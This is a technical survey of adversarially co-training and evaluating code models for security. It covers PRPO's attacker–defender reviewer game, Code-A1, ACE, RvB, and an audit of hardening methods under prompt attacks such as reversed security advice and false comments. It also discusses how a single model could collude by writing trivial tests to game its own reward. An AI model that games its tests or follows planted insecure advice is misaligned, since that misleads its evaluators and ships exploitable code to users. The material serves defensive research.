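In repeated rounds of adversarial training, the attacker's method usually stays the same, so the attacker can run out of useful prompts as the defender improves. Co-training also updates the attacker's weights, rewarding it when the current defender fails, so it can learn approaches that no developer designed.

As of October 2026, no published method seems to train a code-writing model together with a separate attacker and measure the security of the model's code. The closest is Chen and colleagues' self-play method, where the opponent is an earlier version of the same model and the requests never change.

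The evidence on co-training therefore comes from related tasks. The most detailed study is *Peer Pressure*, from Amazon Web Services, whose defender reviews code changes but doesn't write code. The study is only indirect evidence about code generation, because a better reviewer could catch more flaws in generated code but wouldn't necessarily write more secure code itself.

### Why co-training is unstable

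An attacker may settle on one trick, such as adding false comments to the `find_user` request, because each success makes it more likely to use that trick again. The defender then learns to ignore comments but not to avoid copying insecure old code. If the attacker later switches to old code, the defender may stop ignoring comments as it adapts, and the cycle can repeat.

The defender's reward can also be misleading, because it can rise when the attacker has merely stopped improving. Developers can detect this by testing each side against saved early versions of its opponent, or by testing the defender against an attacker that was held out of training.

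### A game of patches and reviews

*Peer Pressure* uses a method called Peer-Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO). Each round starts with a real application, a development task, and a patch that already completes the task. The round also has a type of flaw and a label, which is "vulnerable" 70% of the time and "clean" 30%. The attacker edits the patch, adding one flaw of the given type if the label is "vulnerable" or making a change of similar size that adds no flaw if it is "clean". The defender reads the edited patch and reports how confident it is that the patch is vulnerable. Since the attacker edits both kinds of patch, the defender can't succeed just by recognizing machine-written code.

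Every patch has to pass a gate, F. F is 1 only if the patch applies, builds, passes the existing tests, completes the task and matches its label when the application runs. An exploit must succeed against a vulnerable patch and fail against a clean one. Otherwise F is 0. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{att}}=F\,(1-q),\qquad q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j,$$

where p<sub>j</sub> is the confidence of defender j in the true label. Suppose a patch is vulnerable and four defenders give that answer confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.55, so the attacker earns 0.45. If the patch breaks a test, the attacker earns 0, however many defenders it fooled.

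The attacker also earns a reward when defenders wrongly flag a clean patch. This encourages the attacker to write harmless patches that look dangerous, which give defenders practice at avoiding false alarms. Running the exploit also matters, because a reward based on a static analyser would count flaws that can't be exploited. In a sample of 600 patches, the analyser flagged 35 that no exploit could trigger.

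The defender's reward has to discourage it from flagging everything, because 70% of the labels are "vulnerable". For the version that reviews single patches, the reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{def}}=\frac{1}{\pi_y}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{false alarm}]\right].$$

Here p is the defender's confidence in the true label, and π<sub>y</sub> is how often that label occurs, which is 0.7 for vulnerable patches and 0.3 for clean ones. The penalty λ is adjusted during training to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, and it settled near 0.02. On a vulnerable patch, the reward is 0.71 when p is 0.9 and 0.14 when p is 0.1. The reward for a fully confident correct answer is 0.71 on a vulnerable patch and 1.67 on a clean one, because clean patches are rarer. A defender that always flags with full confidence would average 0.48 per round, while a perfect one would average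 1.

### Matched comparisons and populations

Some rounds are much harder for the attacker than others, so a low reward doesn't always mean a poor attack. PRPO therefore gives two attackers the same condition, meaning the same application, task, flaw type, label and group of defenders. With m attackers on one condition, the advantage of attacker i is its reward minus the mean reward of the others:

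$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq i}R_k$$

If the attacker that earned 0.45 has a peer that earned 0.25, its advantage is +0.20 and the peer's is −0.20. Comparing both attackers with the average reward over all rounds, say 0.5, would instead give −0.05 and −0.25, so training would discourage the better attack as well.

GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt, but all of them come from one model. PRPO compares different models. If ρ is the correlation between their rewards on a shared condition, the variance of the advantage, relative to a comparison with the overall average, is

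$$(1-\rho)\,\frac{m}{m-1}.$$

With two attackers, matching reduces the noise only if the correlation ρ is above 0.5. The measured value was 0.60, which gives a predicted ratio of 0.80, close to the observed 0.77.

PRPO trains four attackers and four defenders. Each consists of a small set of extra weights, about 0.1% of the total, added to a shared model that doesn't change. One side trains while the other stays frozen, and then they swap. Every 50 rounds, the method removes the lowest-scoring model on each side and replaces it with an altered copy of a survivor or a blend of two survivors. The score combines a model's results with how much its behaviour differs from that of its nearest peer, so an unusual attacker can survive a few losses. After training, developers keep only the best defender.

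How replacements are made hardly matters, since plain copies of a survivor worked almost as well. The pressure to stay different matters more, since five of 12 training runs collapsed without replacement and the diversity score, compared with one of 12 for the full method. In a collapsed run, for example, the defender approves nearly everything or the attacker repeats a single strategy.

*Peer Pressure* also claims that a single attacker and defender collapse onto one strategy, but it reports collapse counts only for populations. The closest evidence comes from its separate experiment on harmful requests, where the attacker in a single pair used 3.1 of six families of tactics, compared with 5.4 for a population. That range is clearly narrower, but the attacker did not collapse onto one strategy.

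Co-training also needs a competent attacker at the start. Without supervised training beforehand, only 6% of the attacker's patches passed the gate, and the final defender did worse than one with supervised training alone. The researchers first trained the models on public vulnerability data, then trained the attacker on its own successful patches, which raised the pass rate to 70%. At that rate, both attackers fail the gate in about 9% of rounds and learn nothing from those rounds. At a 25% pass rate, both would fail in 56% of rounds.

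### How well the trained reviewers worked

The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one TypeScript application and tested it on four unseen applications in Go, PHP and Elixir. Balanced accuracy averages the share of vulnerable patches the model flags and the share of clean patches it approves, so guessing gives 50%.

| Reviewer | Training application | Four unseen applications |
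|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Supervised training only | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| One attacker and one defender | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Populations, compared with the overall average | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| Populations, each model compared with its own second attempt | 83.8% | 62.4% |
| PRPO | 87.0% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with written notes on its past reviews | 71.2% | 60.4% |

PRPO beat supervised training by 13.0 points on the training application but by only 5.5 points on unseen ones. Much of what the model learned was therefore specific to one codebase. On the unseen applications, a simple classifier that used only surface features, such as patch size and the number of checks added or removed, reached 57.9%, and the trained reviewer scored about 7 points higher.

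A model compared with its own second attempt, rather than with a peer's attempt, spends both attempts on the same condition, so it trains on half as many conditions. When the researchers doubled this scheme's budget, its score rose to 64.4%, which is not significantly different from PRPO's 64.8%. The benefit of using peers seems to come mostly from covering more conditions with the same number of exploit runs.

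The PRPO reviewer caught 53.0% of vulnerable patches in the unseen applications when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 10% of clean patches, compared with 42.4% after supervised training. Its balanced accuracy at this setting was therefore 71.5%, well above the headline figure, so the standard threshold may be poorly suited to unfamiliar code. But if 5% of real patches were vulnerable, only about 22% of the reviewer's alerts would be correct.

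A separate 9-billion-parameter agent searched whole repositories. In this version, the attacker also earned a reward when the defender pointed to the wrong location. The test used 172 security advisories from the VulnGym benchmark and required the agent to find both where untrusted input enters the program and where it does harm.

| Training of the 9-billion-parameter agent | Advisories found, out of 172 |
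|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Supervised only | 10 |
| One attacker and one defender, one application | 14 |
| PRPO, one application | 18 |
| PRPO, seven applications | 23 |

The gain from 10 to 23 advisories came from several changes. Training a single attacker-defender pair added four advisories over supervised training, using populations with matched comparisons added another four, and widening the range of applications and flaws added five. The agent still missed 87% of the advisories. In the hardest group, it found one of 31, while the best published agent found seven.

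### Did the opponent have to adapt?

*Peer Pressure* tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter reviewer against an attacker that never changed. The reviewer reached 60.8% on unseen applications, 1.5 points better than supervised training and 4.0 points worse than PRPO. The paper concludes that the gain "vanishes against a frozen opponent", but about a quarter of PRPO's gain over supervised training remained.

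The frozen attacker was also weak, because it was taken from the start of training. A co-trained attacker adapts to the defender and eventually becomes much stronger. The researchers could have separated these two effects by freezing the finished attacker and training a new defender against it.

Another experiment froze the model's weights and let it build a written library of lessons from earlier rounds. The model scored 60.5%, so updating the weights added 4.3 points. The library raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on unseen applications only slightly, from 58.9% to 60.4%.

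There is good evidence that both sides improved. The attackers' success rate against the original defenders rose from 19% to 37%, and the defenders' balanced accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%. The attackers' success rate against the current defenders stayed near 14%, which on its own would have suggested no progress. The defenders also caught 94.2% of the patches that had fooled earlier versions, so they seem to have forgotten little.

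The defender reached 62.3% against an attacker from a separate run, but this result is less informative because the paper gives no score for any other defender on the same patches.

### Co-training for correct code

Two other projects do train a model that writes code, but their adversary writes tests and their aim is correctness. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate models. The code model solves programming problems, and the test model reads each solution and writes five tests to break it. The method checks the tests against a known correct solution and discards any whose input makes that solution crash. This check has a similar role to PRPO's gate, since it prevents the test model from winning with invalid tests.

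The method stores tests that the code model has failed in a "Mistake Book". With P<sub>old</sub> for the share of stored tests that a solution passes, P<sub>new</sub> for the share of new tests and V for the share of the test model's answers that are valid, the rewards in the main experiments are

$$R_{\mathrm{code}}=\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\mathrm{old}}+P_{\mathrm{new}}),\qquad R_{\mathrm{test}}=\tfrac{1}{2}V+\tfrac{1}{4}(P_{\mathrm{old}}-P_{\mathrm{new}}+1).$$

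If a solution passes 80% of the stored tests but only 40% of the new ones, and all the new tests are valid, the code model earns 0.60 and the test model earns 0.85. If the solution passed all the new tests, the test model would earn only 0.70.

Wang and colleagues used two models because a single one could collude with itself. Suppose one model writes both the code and the tests, every test is valid and the Mistake Book is empty. The code then earns P<sub>new</sub> and the tests earn 1/2 + (1 − P<sub>new</sub>)/2, so the total is

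$$1+\tfrac{1}{2}P_{\mathrm{new}}.$$

A model that maximized this total would write trivial tests that its own code always passes. The usual remedy is to hide the code from the test writer, but then the tests can't target particular mistakes in that code. The one-model version that Wang and colleagues used for comparison also hides the code, so it doesn't show how often collusion would happen if the test writer could see it.

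The table shows average scores on three sets of ordinary programming problems for Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21% | 60.84% | 68.35% |
| Fixed tests written by people | 56.23% | 65.14% | 70.37% |
| One model in both roles | 55.88% | 64.67% | 70.39% |
| Code-A1 | 56.95% | 66.15% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 did best at every model size, but its lead over training on fixed human-written tests was at most about one point. Hiding the solutions from the test model lowered the smallest code model's score from 56.95% to 55.00%.

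Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the one missing from *Peer Pressure*. They trained a new code model using a fixed set of tests from the finished test model. It scored 56.75%, which is 0.20 points below full co-training and 0.52 points above training with human tests. A strong adversary may therefore provide most of the benefit even if it doesn't adapt, although differences this small could be due to chance.

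The Mistake Book raised the smallest model's score by 1.17 points. Wang and colleagues credit it with preventing old bugs from returning. But the method deletes a stored test as soon as the code passes it, so a bug that returns later goes undetected until the test model writes a similar test. Keeping a sample of the passed tests would better guard against forgetting.

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) uses one model for both roles, with separate extra weights for each. The adversary writes inputs but doesn't predict the correct outputs. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 inputs, and the method runs every program on every input. An input counts as useful if it makes some programs crash or run too long while others finish normally. Training discourages inputs that cause no failures, and the method discards inputs that make every program fail, because they may be invalid.

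These rules reduce the incentive to collude, since a trivial input that every program handles counts as a bad one. The solver also trains only on programs that do well on both the adversary's inputs and the dataset's own tests. ACE needs those tests and their correct answers, but not correct reference programs.

After five rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 46.7% of problems on the first attempt on CodeContests, the source of its training problems, up from 41.7%. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, its first-attempt score rose from 32.4% to 37.5%. Most of the improvement came in the first four or five rounds. ACE usually beat a rival method whose tests include expected outputs, but on MBPP the rival's 7-billion-parameter model solved 29.5% of the problems on the first attempt and ACE's solved 28.8%.

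Crashes are an unreliable measure of security. An input that crashes a server can expose a real flaw, but the earlier `read_note` function returns Bob's diary without any error, so ACE's adversary would count that run as successful. To train for security, the adversary would need an exploit check that detects the leaked file.

### Hardening an application without training

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved the application without changing the models' weights. One agent attacks the running application and reports how it got in. A second agent uses the report to find the cause and patch the source code, and then the attacker tries again. Neither agent remembers earlier rounds, so the patched application is the only record of what they learned.

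The experiment used ten known flaws in a pharmacy management system written in PHP, with Gemini 3.0 Flash as both attacker and defender. A defence succeeded only if the attack failed and the application still worked. The defender's success rate reached 80% in the third round and 90% in the fifth. In a comparison where the agents cooperated instead, up to 60% of the cases ended with a broken service, for instance because the agent had deleted important files. RvB caused no such failures, perhaps because the defender could see from the attack reports exactly what to fix.

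With only ten flaws, each one changes the result by 10 points. A defence also counts as successful whenever the attack fails, whatever the reason. The attacker had found only seven successful exploits by the end, so some of the nine successful defences may involve flaws that it never exploited.

RvB suits a team that needs to secure one existing application, because it requires no training data and works with a commercial model. But the model doesn't improve, so it will make the same mistakes in the next program unless the developer trains it on the patches.

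### Applying co-training to a code writer

A direct test of co-training for secure code generation could combine parts of these methods. The attacker would write programming requests, the defender would answer them, and functional tests and exploits would check the answers.

The attacker's requests would need to be checked, because otherwise it could win by requesting insecure code. A suitable check would require a reference program that meets the whole request, passes the tests and resists the exploits. This program is similar to the correct solution that Code-A1 uses to validate its tests. Producing one for every new request would probably be the hardest part.

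The reward also shouldn't simply increase with the defender's failure rate, p. The attacker would then prefer requests on which the defender always fails, and a method that compares several answers to one request learns nothing from those. One option is to reward requests that divide the answers, as ACE does with its inputs:

$$R_{\mathrm{att}}=G\cdot 4p(1-p)$$

G is 1 if the request passes the gate and 0 otherwise. A valid request that the defender fails on half the time gets a reward of 1, while one it fails on 95% of the time gets only 0.19. This reward would steer the attacker away from the defender's worst failures, so the developer would have to collect the requests that cause them separately and train the defender on repaired answers.

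## Measuring robustness to different kinds of prompt

A hardened model's average security rate can hide a serious weakness on one kind of prompt. The second version of the Virginia Tech team's model, for example, improved on plain requests but got worse in conversations. Evaluations should therefore report a separate result for each kind of prompt.

The earlier `find_user` task can take several of these forms. A plain request only describes the function. An informal rewording might be "how do I get a user out of the db by name?" A sparse-context version puts the task in a file with almost no comments. Reversed security advice changes "keep the name separate from the query" to "don't bother keeping the name separate from the query". Irrelevant code adds functions that the task doesn't need. In a multi-turn version, the user might first ask for a simple lookup and later for a way to sort the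 results. Developers also need to test the model on CWEs and programming languages absent from training.

### An audit of three hardening methods

In January 2026, Tessa and colleagues published an audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. They used GPT-4o to alter the prompts and began with each method's own test set and analyser, which was CodeQL for SVEN and SafeCoder and Bandit for PromSec. The table shows the share of answers in which the analyser found no flaw:

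| Change to the prompt | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 89.0% | 88% |
| Reversed security advice | about 81% | 80.6% | 95% |
| Informal request from a student | about 85% | 86.3% | 90% |
| One comment left, reworded as a question | about 92% | 86.4% | Not tested |
| 200 lines of code in unused functions | Not tested | Not tested | 98% |

Reversed advice hurt SVEN and SafeCoder the most, lowering their scores by about 13 and 8 percentage points. In one example, the new comment was an instruction to skip checking where some data came from, with a warning that skipping this check is a serious security risk. SafeCoder then wrote a function that loads the data without any check.

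With SVEN's insecure prefix, reversed advice raised the share of secure answers from 35.2% to 46.3%. The new comments therefore seem to weaken SVEN's control in both directions, rather than simply making the model follow bad advice.

SVEN's score fell by 9 points on the informal requests and SafeCoder's by 3, but these requests changed more than the style. GPT-4o was told to write a student's request that would "explicitly or implicitly" call for behaviour leading to the flaw. The version with one comment reworded as a short question tests style more cleanly, since its instructions didn't require a flaw. SafeCoder's score fell by 2.2 points when all comments but one were removed, and by only another 0.4 when the remaining comment was reworded as a question. Informal wording by itself may therefore do little harm.

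### Why PromSec seemed to improve

PromSec improves the prompt without changing the model's weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a program and an analyser checks it. If the analyser finds a flaw, PromSec converts the program into graphs of its syntax, order of execution and flow of data, and a separate neural network uses the graphs to repair it. PromSec then derives a better prompt from the repaired program, and GPT-3.5 uses it to write a new program. The loop ends when the analyser finds no flaws or PromSec reaches a limit on attempts.

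The audit used Bandit both to guide this loop and to compute the final score, so an attack was unlikely to lower it. A more confusing prompt could instead lead to more attempts. Tessa and colleagues think the extra attempts explain the improvement, though they don't report how many attempts each version took.

Some of the attacks may also have helped the systems they targeted. One was supposed to add hints that encourage insecure code, but its instructions were for GPT-4o to act as a security expert and label every flaw in the program with its CWE number and an example exploit. One of the resulting comments reads "CWE-89: SQL Injection vulnerability here!" The repair system can use such a comment to find what to fix, and PromSec's score rose from 88% to 94%.

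A high score also doesn't mean that the code works. In one task, PromSec's program had to read data from a web request, but it crashed because it called a method that the request object doesn't have. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified the program as secure.

### Analysers and tests give very different results

The audit's second part tested all three methods on the same 67 Python tasks from CodeSecEval, a benchmark whose unit tests check both security and functionality. With ten samples per task, each method should have produced 670 programs. Missing programs counted as failures.

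| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL found no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Bandit found no flaw | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o judged the program secure | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Passed the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Didn't run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| No program produced | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |

CodeQL passed 65% to 99% of the expected programs, but only 3% to 13% were secure and functional according to the unit tests. Much of the gap comes from broken code. For PromSec, at least 58% of the programs must have passed CodeQL without running correctly, because the share that passed CodeQL and the share that didn't run correctly add up to far more than 100%.

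Tessa and colleagues didn't run the original models on the same tasks, so their comparison can't establish their conclusion that these methods make code less functional. SVEN's underlying models were already weak. The largest one solved only 18.6% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt without SVEN and 16.9% with it, so hardening probably didn't cause most of its failures on harder tasks.

At least one of the unit tests also looks faulty. The prompt asks for a function that decodes a login token and loads it with `cPickle`, a Python tool that can run malicious code hidden in the data. But the test supplies a token in JSON, which `cPickle` can't read, so a program that follows the instructions will fail even on a legitimate token. If other tasks have similar problems, the true rates are higher than those in the table.

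### How much of the collapse came from the attacks

According to the audit's abstract, the share of code that is both secure and functional will "collapse to 3 to 17%" under attack. This can be checked against the next table, which compares results before and after the two attacks that Tessa and colleagues applied to the CodeSecEval tasks. They define the joint rate as the share of programs that pass CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests.

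| Method and prompt | Programs produced | Published joint rate | Passed the unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, original | 79.4% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| SVEN, reversed advice | 63.0% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| SVEN, informal request | 55.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder, original | 73.4% | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| SafeCoder, reversed advice | 77.8% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeCoder, informal request | 45.7% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| PromSec, original | 100% | 15.5% | 13.3% |
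| PromSec, reversed advice | 100% | 17.6% | 3.1% |
| PromSec, informal request | 100% | 15.2% | 4.8% |

The joint rates were already between 7.0% and 15.5% before any attack. Reversed advice barely changed them, and two of the three rose slightly. Informal requests cut the rates for SVEN and SafeCoder by more than half, partly because the models often produced no code. Among the programs SafeCoder did produce, the joint rate fell from about 14% to 9%.

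The joint rates also contain an error. A program can't pass all four checks without passing the unit tests, so the joint rate can't exceed the unit-test rate, but it does in all nine rows. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the joint rates are almost identical to the share of programs that GPT-4o judged secure. The published figures therefore probably combine the three security checks and leave out the unit tests.

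The unit-test rates are a better guide, and they fell under attack. PromSec's rate dropped from 13.3% to 3.1% with reversed advice, or from about nine tasks to two. This contradicts the improvement Bandit recorded.

Stricter measurement explains most of the drop in SVEN's score. Without an attack, SVEN scored 93.7% on its own test set, checked with CodeQL, and 5.8% on CodeSecEval, checked with unit tests. The reversed-advice attack then lowered the score by another 4.5 points. The two test sets contain different tasks, so some of the first drop may be due to harder tasks.

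None of the three methods trains a model on repeated attacks, and the underlying models are several years old. The audit therefore gives developers a reason to try adversarial training, but it can't show whether doing so would solve the problem.

### The best evidence for each kind of prompt

Evidence on the other kinds of prompt often comes from models without special security training. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, gave ten models more and less complete versions of the same tasks. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, compared single requests with conversations across 32 models. These studies can show which prompts are difficult, but a model trained for security might respond differently.

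| Kind of prompt | Best evidence | Result | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Tessa and colleagues | SVEN 93.7% and SafeCoder 89.0% secure, but 5.8% and 3.0% secure and functional on other tasks | CodeQL, then unit tests |
| Informal rewording | Tessa and colleagues | SVEN down 9 points, SafeCoder down 3 | CodeQL |
| Sparse context | Wang, Zhong and colleagues | Flaws in working code up from 18.6% to 23.0% when requests leave out important details | Automatic review using expert checklists |
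| Reversed security advice | Tessa and colleagues | SVEN down 13 points, SafeCoder down 8 | CodeQL |
| Irrelevant material | Rawal and colleagues | OpenAI's o4-mini at 56.8% secure and functional without unrelated earlier requests, 58% with them | Tests that run the code |
| Several turns | Rawal and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 down from 51.9% secure and functional to between 30.8% and 47.7% | Tests that run the code |
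| Unseen CWEs | Chen and colleagues | 13% to 47% fewer flaws after training | Judging model |
| Unseen languages | Liu and colleagues | Higher security scores in all eight languages after training focused on Python | CodeGuru |

The percentages come from different models, tasks and oracles, so they don't show which kind of prompt is hardest.

### Vague requests and security advice

Wang, Zhong and colleagues wrote four versions of each of 165 Python tasks, ranging from an expert's full specification to a beginner's rough idea. None of the prompts mentioned security. The share of working programs with a flaw, averaged equally over eight groups of CWEs, rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, 23.0% and 33.8% as the prompts became less complete.

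Most of the increase came in the last step, where the prompts also contained contradictory requirements, so vagueness alone may account for only four or five of the 15 points.

The effect also depended on the type of flaw. Between the most and least complete versions of the prompts, access-control flaws rose from 13.6% to 49.8%, while the group that includes injection stayed at about 31%. A vague request often leaves out which users are allowed to do what, so the model has to fill in those rules. Even a complete request for a database search may not mention injection.

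Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning made little difference. For the most complete version of the prompts, the average was 18.6% with the original wording and 19.2% with each of two rewordings. The differences between complete and vague prompts also appeared in Java and, less consistently, in C and C++. The paper labels its figures for agreement among the people who checked the prompts as placeholders, which is a weakness.

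Other studies suggest that adding detail doesn't always help. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025) tested generated Chrome extensions and found that more detailed descriptions increased the vulnerability rate in most models. This may be because longer descriptions include more features, and each feature can introduce a flaw. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) found that changing the structure of prompts for Python code mainly changed which weaknesses appeared. A developer who reports only the total could miss such a shift, so it helps to report results for each CWE too.

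Although reversed advice can make code less secure, good advice seems to make it only slightly more secure. In *Broken by Default* (2026), instructions to follow security best practices reduced the average vulnerability rate of five models from 64.8% to 60.8%. Memory-allocation flaws remained almost as common. Each model was tested on only 50 prompts, so one program changes a model's rate by two points, and GPT-4o's improvement from 66% to 58% amounts to four programs. Rawal and colleagues gave models more specific advice about the flaw each task might lead to, and the share of secure, working answers to single requests rose by 1 to 6 points in four models.

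Developers should score reversed advice separately from false comments, such as a comment claiming that the username has already been checked. A model can ignore a false comment without disobeying anyone, so separate scores would show whether a hardened model has become more careful or just less obedient.

### Irrelevant material and conversations

The irrelevant code in Tessa and colleagues' audit was mostly harmless filler, such as `unused_var1 = 1`. It tests whether clutter distracts the model, but not whether the model copies a bad example. The earlier version of `find_user` with an old, insecure query in the same file would be a harder test.

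Rawal and colleagues placed two unrelated requests before the real one to test the effect of clutter. This hardly affected most of the six models they tried, though a few open models did slightly worse. Models did much worse when the requests were related. In one conversation, the user asks for a function that runs a fixed shell command, then asks for it to run any command a user supplies. The finished program has to do the same thing as one written from a single request, so the same tests apply to both.

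These 2,376 conversations are based on 792 tasks in six programming languages, and each conversation contains three requests. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4, which had the highest average in conversations. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Type of conversation | Secure and functional | Functional but insecure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 51.9% | 12.7% | 20% |
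| User adds features | 30.8% | 14.7% | 32% |
| User changes earlier requirements | 41.7% | 13.5% | 24% |
| User asks for cleaner code | 47.7% | 11.1% | 19% |

When the user adds features, the share of programs that both work and are secure falls by 21 percentage points, mostly because fewer programs work. Among those that do work, the share with security flaws rises from 20% to 32%. Requests for cleaner code have almost no effect on security.

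Some of the programs may have broken because of how they were scored. In conversations that add features, Rawal and colleagues joined the code from all three answers before testing it. If a model rewrites the whole program each time, the combined file can define the same function more than once, which is an error in languages such as Go.

The answer format also affects results. When six models returned only their edits instead of a complete program, the share of secure, working code fell by 2 to 20 percentage points. A developer whose product applies edits to existing files should test it with edit-only answers.

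Attackers can also spread an attack over several turns. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *RedCoder* that an automated attacker could provoke more vulnerable code through conversation than earlier attack methods could. The weaker multi-turn results of Liu and colleagues on malicious requests suggest that hardening a model on single prompts may not prepare it for such attacks.

### New flaws, languages and applications

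To test a model on unseen CWEs, developers have to leave some types of flaw out of training. Leaving out whole groups of related CWEs is safer, because a model that learned to prevent command injection under one CWE number could otherwise get credit for preventing an "unseen" flaw that is closely related but has a different number.

Training can make flaws unseen in training more common. Chen and colleagues reduced such flaws with Tree-like Self-Play, but ordinary fine-tuning on secure code increased them from 30 to 58 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs. The fine-tuned model also solved 73.3% of HumanEval problems, up from 51.6%, so it may have written more complete programs, with more places for flaws to occur. Counting flaws without testing whether the programs work can't rule this out.

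Unseen languages need separate tests because a model trained only on Python has little chance to learn to avoid the memory errors common in C. New applications also need separate tests, since the co-trained reviewer in *Peer Pressure* scored 22 points lower on unfamiliar applications than on the one it trained on.

### Scoring every version of a task

Separate averages for each kind of prompt can still hide failures. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 of 100 plain requests and on 80 of 100 informal versions of the same tasks. It handles both versions of 80 tasks if it fails on the same 20 each time, but of only 60 if it fails on a different 20. The averages are the same in both cases, but the model is much more sensitive to wording in the second.

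A robust rate captures this difference by counting a task only if the model succeeds on every version:

$$\text{Robust rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_k s_{i,k}$$

N is the number of tasks, and s<sub>i,k</sub> is 1 if the answer to version k of task i is secure and functional, and 0 otherwise. This is close to the min-max problem, but it uses a fixed list of versions instead of everything an attacker could try.

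The robust rate also falls by chance as the number of versions grows. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt will succeed on all four versions only 66% of the time, even if the wording has no effect. Developers can correct for this by running the original prompt four times and using the share of tasks with four successes as a baseline.

### A minimum protocol

A basic evaluation of a hardened model could follow these rules:

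1. Use a held-out attacker that can adapt to the finished model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most of the language-model defences they tested failed against adaptive attackers, even though many had originally seemed almost perfect.
2. Check security with an oracle that played no part in training, preferably one that runs the code.
3. Count an answer as successful only if it is both secure and functional, and count missing answers as failures. Report this rate for every kind of prompt, before and after hardening.
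4. Measure over-refusal in single requests and conversations. Rawal and colleagues saw no refusals of single requests, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7% of comparable requests in conversations.
5. Use enough prompts to detect the differences that matter, and publish a confidence interval with every rate.

For the last rule, suppose a model gives secure answers to 160 of 200 prompts, or 80%. The approximate 95% confidence interval is

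$$0.80\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{200}}=0.80\pm0.055.$$

The true rate could therefore plausibly be from about 74% to 86%. This range is too wide to detect a drop of 3 points, like SafeCoder's on informal requests. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side would take about 680 prompts of each kind.

Sampling more answers to the same prompts helps less than adding new prompts, because a model tends to make the same mistake repeatedly. With n prompts, m answers to each and a correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt, the effective sample size is

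$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Tessa and colleagues' 67 tasks, with ten samples each, give 670 programs. If the correlation between samples for the same task is 0.5, these provide only as much information as about 122 independent programs. At a rate of 80%, the margin of error would then be about 7 percentage points instead of 3.

Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts is more efficient. Suppose the new version fixes 20 of the 200 answers and breaks 8, for a net gain of 12 answers, or 6 points. The standard error is approximately

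$$\frac{\sqrt{20+8}}{200}\approx0.026,$$

or 2.6 points, so the gain is about 2.3 standard errors and is probably real. If the developer had tested the two versions on separate sets of 200 prompts, with success rates near 80%, the standard error would have been about 4 points and the same gain could easily have been chance.
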